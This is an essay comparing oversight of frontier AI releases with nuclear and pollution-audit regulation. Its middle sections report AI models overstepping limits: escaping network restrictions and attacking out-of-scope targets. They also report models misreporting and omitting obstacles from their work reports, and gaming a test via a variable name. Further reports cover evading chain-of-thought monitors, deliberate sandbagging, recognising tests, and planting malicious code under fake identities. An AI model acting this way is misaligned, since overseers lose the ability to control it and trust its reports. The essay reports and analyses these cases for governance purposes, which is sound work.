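Near the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors' readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

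| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, and not just from better auditors joining the experiment.

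About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers limit their influence. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

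The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits raised the chance of detection, p, for every plant, but this does little when the penalty, F, is close to zero. Only the dirtiest plants faced a penalty large enough to make cleaning up worthwhile.

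Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their results don't separate the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

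Nuclear regulators could borrow parts of this system. An agency could assign peer reviewers at random from a qualified list, pay them from a common fee, and have a second team repeat a sample of their work. NRC staff may already audit the closure of a finding, so a random sample would be a small change. Errors would be harder to identify than in pollution readings, which have a right answer, because two good analysts can disagree about how often an operator will make a mistake. Paying reviewers for agreeing with the second team could encourage them to guess what it will say. Plosser and Santos similarly worry that comparing banks could lead them to report what they expect other banks to report.

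### Penalties for a firm with little to lose

Losing a process approval is a natural penalty for abusing it, but it is a weaker deterrent for firms that expect to close soon. Suppose an approval saves a company $10 million a year. A company that expects to operate for another ten years would lose about $100 million, ignoring interest, while one that expects to close in a year would lose only $10 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $10 million for the first company and $1 million for the second. Fines have the same weakness, because a bankrupt company may never pay them.

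A regulator can collect a deposit in advance, so that the money is available even if the company fails. Gujarat's regulator had already required about 3% of the plants in the study to post this kind of financial guarantee. The weakest firms may be unable to afford one, but that is a useful warning, and a regulator could then review their assessments one by one.

The regulator could also make a firm's finances one of the approved limits. If reserves fell below a set level, the firm would temporarily lose the right to rely on its own assessments, or would face many more checks. The bank studies strongly support this idea, since banks with low capital were more likely to shade their risk estimates, and supervisors can see a bank's capital ratio. Such a rule would put extra pressure on a firm that is already struggling, so the regulator would need enough staff to take over the reviews quickly.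 Otherwise, a temporary shortage of money could halt safe work for a long time.

The condition applies to individuals too. Plosser and Santos note that banks allocate capital internally, so a department can gain from a low estimate even if the whole bank doesn't need the relief. Similarly, a company that plans fifty years ahead may employ a manager who will get a bonus this year and leave the next. A regulator can reduce that gain by requiring risk assessors to report to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result. It can also make detection more likely by protecting employees who report being pressured, a protection Boeing's certification staff needed.

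Penalties can't deter people from making mistakes they don't know they are making. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case seem to have believed that the aircraft was safe, so a larger fine might not have changed what they wrote. A second team could have found the mistake by checking a random sample of the hazards the first team had closed, without proving what anyone intended.

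## How are frontier AI release decisions reviewed today?

A developer of frontier AI doesn't need anyone's approval for the methods it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas a bank needs its supervisor's approval before it can use its own risk models to set its capital. The AI developer writes its own rules, tests the model, judges the results and usually decides alone whether to release it. Outside organizations test some models before launch, and recent laws require developers to publish their rules and follow them. The US government also tests models before release under a nominally voluntary program.

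OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model at the start of September 2026, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of that month, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Four weeks from warning to launch

OpenAI's release decisions follow its Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy governing the company's precautions. The framework sets High and Critical thresholds for several kinds of dangerous ability, and a model that reaches either one needs stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

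On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met this threshold, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, and began monitoring every use in which the model acted on its own, including during training. It had reason for caution because in July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model can do harm before it is released.

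OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept one large run on hold until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. The two companies may have faced different risks, but each applied rules it had written for itself, so there was no common standard for judging which was right.

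On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It launched the model two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

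### How OpenAI measured the danger

A developer publishes its test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgment went into the Critical finding. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and exploited a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from more recently disclosed flaws.

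The company's own experts then had Astra attack a web browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to give it any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

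Irregular, an outside security company, got a less clear-cut result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully protected target. To its credit, OpenAI chose the stricter classification, though it could have used this result to argue that Astra fell short of Critical.

The results of the biological tests depend even more on where OpenAI sets the marks. For the High threshold, OpenAI compares the model's scores with those of human experts, and Astra beat three of the four marks once the company counted its refusals to answer as successes. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests, three of them new. In one, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. It scored 0.40, below the mark of 0.60 that OpenAI had set after internal discussion and a survey of 14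 outside experts. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that setting this mark was difficult. Astra fell short on all four Critical tests, so OpenAI treated it as High.

The NRC's limits on added risk also depend partly on judgment, but the NRC sets them and the operator has to meet them. OpenAI chooses its own tests, sets the passing thresholds and decides when to retire a test. It often has good reasons. For example, it retired one biology test partly because some versions of the model had used a variable name in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect. An outside reviewer would still want to know whether a replacement test was harder or easier to pass.

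OpenAI also uses screening. On 22 September it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra system card in an appendix. It did not run the Critical biology tests on Luna because Luna had scored below an older model on every High test. This is a sensible way to save effort if a model that does worse on the easier tests also does worse on the harder ones.

### Who decided, and on what argument

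OpenAI staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report on Astra. It informed a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, and then the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. The public system card summarizes the report but omits details that could help attackers. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision. The board can reverse that decision, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

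OpenAI uses several safeguards for Astra. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software checks conversations for misuse. Another system monitors whether Astra acts beyond its instructions, and can pause or end the task.

This last system relies partly on reading the model's "chain of thought", the notes it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI found that these notes had become less revealing. In one experiment, it told Astra to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that could read only the notes caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra secretly tried to underperform in a test, the company probably could not catch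 it reliably.

This finding is awkward because a model's classification as High or Critical depends on such tests. OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing Astra anyway. The worst results came when researchers had told the model to evade the monitors. In a different experiment, a monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its notes caught every attack on a decoy target. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

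The first two reasons are fairly strong. The third depends on Astra behaving in tests as it does in ordinary use, and outside testers had doubts about that. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A caution that important should have been in the card on launch day.

OpenAI also promised not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models would behave well, but it did not give a number for that limit. An inspector can check the limits in a nuclear operator's process approval, but a limit without a number is much harder to enforce, even for OpenAI's own staff.

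### What the outside testers could do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly prohibited it. In some runs, it tried to slip malicious code into a simulated open-source project, first creating fake identities and making useful contributions to win the developers' trust.

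These results are an important addition to OpenAI's own, which alone might suggest that the problem had gone away. In OpenAI's decoy test, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoy in 56% of runs and Astra never did. AISI's results are also limited, because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. It might behave better when it believes the targets are real, and AISI was running more experiments to find out.

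Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. Apollo saw little misbehavior. In 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the most intensive setting, Astra wrote that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because of this awareness and the short testing period. AISI also had limited time and could not finish some of its tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring.

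SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's abilities and safeguards. Four private companies looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

Outside testers like Astra's have a weaker position than nuclear peer reviewers, who work from a published standard and whose findings the operator has to answer. Astra's testers reported what they had time to find, and OpenAI decided what those findings meant for the launch. Apollo warned that its own results proved little, but no rule gives a tester more time after such a warning.

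### One model held back, the next one released

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

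Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Persistence makes a model more useful but also more likely to continue after it should have stopped, so OpenAI had to weigh it against the risk of unauthorized actions.

The decision shows that a developer's internal review can stop a release without an order from a regulator. It is harder to tell how strict the review's standard was. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper version, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both models left obstacles out of their reports on their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. In early tests they were also easier to persuade to break their rules, so OpenAI made them refuse more requests. The company was still investigating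 the omissions.

OpenAI held back one model partly because of how it reported its work, and seven weeks later released another that had become worse in a similar respect. The company may consider failing to mention an obstacle less serious than falsely reporting an action, or the change may have been small. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times without a published limit on such behavior.

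According to the new system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had promised in September not to let this ability grow beyond a limit. Mowshowitz also argues that similar scores on alignment tests may mean that developers are losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which supports this worry but doesn't prove that the model behaves worse outside tests.

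OpenAI has since acknowledged part of the problem in a statement of 3 December, summarized in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). It explained that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can learn to recognize the tests. It now combines such tests with monitoring of real use and with AI "auditors" that search for bad behavior. OpenAI also made the mildly reassuring finding that models that reasoned more about how they were being graded obeyed warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests.

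GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public release to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. Before using the model more widely inside the company, OpenAI tested its behavior and built a central system called Control Room that can stop the model's work. Wider internal use may deserve as much review as the public launch. On 20 September, a model in training had found a way around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, and Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. A regulator who reviewed only release decisions would have had no part in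 the internal testing, the response to the incident, or the decision to resume training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 launch, describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release. This division is sensible, and an outside reviewer could follow it too.

### State laws examine the developer's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

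California can therefore examine the written framework and whether the developer follows it. The state doesn't approve the framework or the assessment of a particular model, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop a release. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. The report defends the approach partly as a way to gather evidence, because AI changes so fast that a detailed rule might soon be useless, but a government that waits for certainty may act too late.

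The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that skipped a safeguard its framework required could face a penalty. However, a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, much as Anthropic in February 2026 changed its commitment to pause development. The law also gives developers some reason to write vague frameworks, because strict, precise ones are easier to break.

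New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have required a judgment about each model, which the developer would have made first. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, with a framework, incident reports and fines.

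Illinois's SB 315 resembles California's law but adds annual audits from 2028. These audits are the closest state law comes to process-based review, because an outsider examines how the developer works as well as what it publishes. How much they achieve will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, which greatly affected the accuracy of pollution audits in Gujarat.

Two California bills from 2025 deal with outside checkers. Under SB 813, as introduced, the state would authorize private organizations to certify developers' models, and certification would help a developer defend itself if sued over harm. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would require a developer to get a certificate before releasing a model. An obvious risk of SB 813 is that developers will look for the organization with the easiest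 standard. The state could limit this by checking a sample of each organization's work.

### Europe can act after the release

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test the models, assess and reduce society-wide risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, normally before launch, a report on each new model. In many cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

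The AI Office can thus see both the process and the assessment of a particular model, but developers don't need it to approve either before a launch. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, impose fines, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This gives it a power that the American states lack. Withdrawal works best for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off. The Commission can't get back copies that people have already downloaded.

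### Testing by the US government

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up a voluntary program for testing frontier models. According to Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026), the rules were nearly final by late July, but it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover, and whether companies could really decline. Semafor reports that the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The White House discussed its evaluation framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and does not plan to publish the details.

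Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was the program's harshest early critic. Writing in a personal capacity, he argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June that the voluntary program was really a licensing system. He cited the administration's decision to revoke public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. According to Ball, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a license, so he predicted that officials would refuse every request for a broad release until they had a standard.

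He also described how delay hurts developers, who earn back much of the cost of training in the few months before competitors catch up. As a rough illustration, if a model leads for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time, and a second submission brings the total to a third. Ball's employer benefits from faster releases, so he has reason to stress these losses, but his argument about unknown criteria is still sound, because even an honest developer can't prepare good evidence without knowing what the reviewers want to see.

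His prediction was too pessimistic. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, a far stronger model than GPT-5.6, to ordinary subscribers. The public can't tell whether officials settled on a standard or decided case by case.

Semafor columnist Reed Albergotti is less concerned about the secrecy. He argues that nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a model is safe, so the government isn't hiding one. He thinks the program's real purpose is to give the government early notice of what new models can do, including in cyberattacks, and that it might reasonably want to keep this information private. If he is right, people should not treat a model that has been through the program as approved.

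The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them. It could still publish what evidence developers must submit, how officials will judge it, and what happens if a model fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the plans its reviewers follow, and companies still find its reviews demanding. Publishing these rules would also let officials show that they had treated competing companies alike.

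Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top models from American developers and leave out cheaper ones. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity, although programmers pay only a quarter as much for Sol. In an OpenAI test on recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%. Measured ability would be a better test than price of which models need review.

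### Promises to let outsiders in

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes the accord as voluntary, covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who examines a company's internal controls is reviewing its process, much as ONR's inspectors did at Sellafield. But ONR can take enforcement action after a review, whereas a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

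Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to accepting evaluators from outside organizations who would work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could be much better placed than Apollo was with its three days, because they might see early test results and records of internal disagreements. Records of that kind would have exposed the trouble at Boeing and PIP.

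Access alone won't be enough. Boeing's authorized representatives worked inside the company and still didn't pass bad news on to the FAA. The pledges will be more useful if evaluators can choose what to examine, must report serious problems to someone outside the company, and don't depend on it for their next contract.

### Proposals for a power to stop

In the autumn Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The federal government could block a release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI that had escaped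 human control.

This combines regular outside review with a power to stop a particular model, which no American law covered here provides. The word "imminent" would make the test hard to apply. If officials had received OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra before the launch, they would have learned that the model could break into a well-protected browser and that its safeguards usually prevented this. It would be equally hard to prove or disprove from this evidence that a disaster was imminent. Under Anthropic's test, as reported, such doubt would tend to favor release, whereas it counts against a nuclear operator, which has to show that its plant is safe enough.

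Members of Congress also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who supports the bill, it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. That would help during testing or after a release has gone wrong, but it wouldn't settle who decides whether to release a model. When The Business Times reported on Anthropic's draft, the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight.

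Singer and colleagues want California to build on its law by strengthening the organizations that evaluate AI, making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that can do AI research by itself. Strengthening the evaluators may be the hardest, because few people have the necessary skills. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and another has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Because there are so few experts, AI evaluation will need rules on independence, as nuclear peer review does.

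Britain's AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and can't block a release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November.

### Who examines what

In the table, "framework" means the developer's written rules for managing risk.

| Arrangement | What it examines | Who reviews | Who can stop a release |
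|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Each model and its safeguards | OpenAI's staff and Safety Advisory Group, with some outside testers | OpenAI's leadership or board |
| California, SB 53 | The framework and adherence to it | State officials | The developer; the state can seek penalties |
| California, SB 813 (as introduced) | Models whose developers seek certification | Private organizations that the state authorizes | The developer |
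| California, AB 1405 (as introduced) | The conduct of AI auditors | A state agency | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The framework and adherence to it | State officials | The developer; the state can seek penalties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The framework, with annual audits from 2028 | Auditors and state officials | The developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The framework, the assessment of each model and, if necessary, the model | The Commission's AI Office, with independent evaluators in many cases | The developer before launch; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards |
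| US federal testing | The most powerful models | Federal officials, using unpublished criteria | Formally the developer; in practice the administration has restricted access to models |
| White House accord | Internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | The developer |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer's work, from the inside | Outside organizations | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Each model, with test results | Independent evaluators and the federal government | The federal government, if the risk is imminent |

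## How do the incentives of AI developers differ from those of nuclear operators?

Most current reviews of AI models depend on the developer to test honestly and report what it finds. The NRC depends on nuclear operators in much the same way, but operators have reasons to be honest that AI developers mostly lack. They earn money from one plant over decades, they would have to help pay for each other's accidents, and they send staff to evaluate each other's plants. Even so, one operator misled the NRC about a reactor that turned out to be badly corroded.

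### Paying for someone else's accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs what operators owe the public after a nuclear accident. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, all operators share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor they own. The pool covers 95 reactors, so it could raise about $15 billion. The act caps the operators' total liability slightly above that amount, and if the damage exceeded the cap, Congress would decide whether to provide more.

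Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant causes $3 billion of damage. The site's own insurance pays the first $500 million, and the other $2.5 billion is split equally among 95 reactors, at about $26 million each. A company with ten reactors would then pay about $263 million for an accident at a plant it doesn't own, which gives it a good reason to care how other companies run their plants.

The same arithmetic gives a company less reason to worry about causing an accident itself. If it owns one reactor, it pays $26 million, or 1%, of the excess, and its competitors pay the rest. It would still probably lose its reactor, which is worth far more than its share of the damages. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that some critics call the system an unjustified subsidy. Supporters answer that it guarantees compensation that victims might otherwise get later or not at all.

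Claims and legal costs from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 came to about $71 million. Private insurers had $140 million available, so the shared layer of insurance was not needed. But Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, argues that the accident made operators belatedly realize they were each other's insurers. Operators probably also feared the public's reaction. An operator's share of the damages is capped, but an accident at one plant can turn a whole country against nuclear power.

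### Inspectors from other plants

The operators responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that sets standards for running a plant and checks whether its members meet them. Every company licensed to operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Its evaluation teams include staff from other plants, and each evaluation ends with a written report and an overall score.

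INPO has no legal powers, but it can penalize a member that ignores it. It first takes the problem to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. It also shares its reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual insurer, and the results affect members' premiums. The NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for cleaning up after an accident, and only this insurer currently provides it. A suspended company could therefore have trouble getting the insurance it needs to run its plant. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), no suspension had been necessary by then.

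INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. This makes it hard for the public to judge how strict they are, especially as INPO's board consists mostly of the chief executives of the companies it evaluates. If INPO learns that a company has broken a federal regulation and not reported it, however, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out, a duty that Boeing's authorized representatives often did not have.

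Operators also make money from many of the improvements INPO wants. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In the early 1980s, a typical plant had six automatic shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its possible output. By 2007, most plants had none and the median output was above 91%. These are INPO's own figures, and the improvement can't all be attributed to INPO because the NRC's rules and the operators' experience also changed over that period. The figures still suggest that a well-run plant is usually both safer and more profitable.

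### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten away the steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the pressure of the coolant. If the lining had failed, the reactor would have begun losing coolant.

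The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, was a member of INPO and had the same long-term reasons for caution as other operators. The NRC also stations resident inspectors at plants. According to Congress's audit agency (GAO, 2004), staff at the plant showed a resident inspector a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid during the refuelling outage in 2000.

In 2001 the NRC asked operators to inspect this part of their reactors for cracks. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its next refuelling outage, arguing that this would limit workers' exposure to radiation and add little risk. NIRS's *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account by an antinuclear group, says NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the reactor down by the end of December, then accepted 16 February as a compromise date. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014)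 reports that the company later admitted the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant running past December.

The delay gave FirstEnergy about seven more weeks of operation. The plant then stayed closed for two years, and the company agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects. It would have been better off inspecting the lid early, but the threat of a long closure only deters managers who believe it could happen to them. FirstEnergy's own investigators later found that managers had focused on production and done the minimum needed to satisfy the regulations, so staff had come to accept a deteriorating plant.

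The NRC had also misjudged the plant. In April 2002 it announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top performers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response* points out that the NRC reported the same day that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island. The NRC later required at least 90% coverage for resident inspector posts and began examining whether operators' staff put safety first.

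The NRC is now moving toward less inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the top performance category, and even these receive thousands of hours of inspection. In 2026 NRC staff proposed changes to the program, partly to comply with a presidential order to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he told Camacho that INPO's evaluations are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh worked at INPO, on loan from a nuclear company, before he joined the Commission. But Davis-Besse was overseen by both INPO and the NRC, so it gives little support for relying on either one alone.

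### What is different about AI developers

An AI developer has much less time to earn back its investment than a nuclear operator, because competitors may catch up within months and customers can go elsewhere while a model is delayed. An operator whose reactor restarts a month late loses a month's sales but can keep selling electricity for decades.

The developer also needs new money more often than a nuclear operator does. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. A frank risk assessment that delayed an important product during such talks could cost a company far more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Investors can also push for caution, since a disaster might wipe out their investment, but they see the effect of a delay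 at once and may never see the benefit of an avoided accident.

No American law makes one AI developer pay for another's accident, and a competitor might gain customers from it. Developers share some political risk, since the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, would apply to OpenAI's competitors too. But developers have nothing like INPO, whose evaluators come from other companies and whose scores affect a member's insurance.

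Safety and profit also coincide less often in AI than in nuclear power. Nobody pays extra for electricity from a reactor with a higher chance of core damage, but customers will pay for a model that is better at finding software flaws, an ability that can also help attackers. Preventing a model from misreporting its work or going beyond its instructions serves both safety and profit, because customers dislike such behavior. A regulator can therefore expect developers to look harder for unreliable behavior than for reasons to restrict a valuable ability.

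Nuclear operators such as the South Texas Project asked for process approval to save money, which the NRC could help them do because its ordinary rules were so strict. An American AI developer doesn't formally need permission to release a model, so process approval would add work without removing much. The main exception is the federal testing program, where a developer would have a good reason to open its methods to inspection if doing so let it skip some of the 30-day waits. Without stricter ordinary rules to avoid, developers are unlikely to volunteer as South Texas did.

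### New nuclear companies behave more like AI developers

These differences come from the business as well as the technology. Many of the new American reactor companies, for example, are startups that have never run a reactor and need to show investors quick progress. Camacho reports that of nine companies in an Energy Department program to build test reactors quickly, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers. A former NRC official said that these companies are trying to make money and will question anything that doesn't directly help them do so.

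The evidence is preliminary. Many of the companies have only designs so far, Oklo hopes to join, and INPO has early agreements or contacts with a dozen more. Some of the reluctance is reasonable. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. But if handling nuclear fuel were enough to make a company want to join INPO, these companies would be quicker to sign up. Established operators have seen what an accident does to the industry and have valuable plants to lose.

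Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, warn that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms they want to power their data centers, and that this conflict of interest could weaken safety culture. They are critics of the AI industry's whole involvement in nuclear power, and their warning is about what may happen. The warning is plausible because an investor that urgently needs electricity has a reason to press for reactors to start early.

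### Leaders and followers

AI developers also differ from each other, and a developer's position in the race may matter as much as its stated values. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them models a technology race and finds particular danger when the competitors are closely matched. A developer six months ahead can spend two months on extra tests and still release first, but a developer three weeks ahead would lose its lead by running the same tests. In the model, spending on safety can even increase risk by encouraging companies to release immature systems sooner.

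Anthropic has written this logic into its own policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it revised the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it and build the dangerous model anyway. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses when the race is closest. A "significant lead" is also hard for an outsider to measure. For a regulator, this means a developer's promises may depend on what its competitors do. This resembles the finding that banks understated their risks most when they were short of capital.

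### Statements and costly acts

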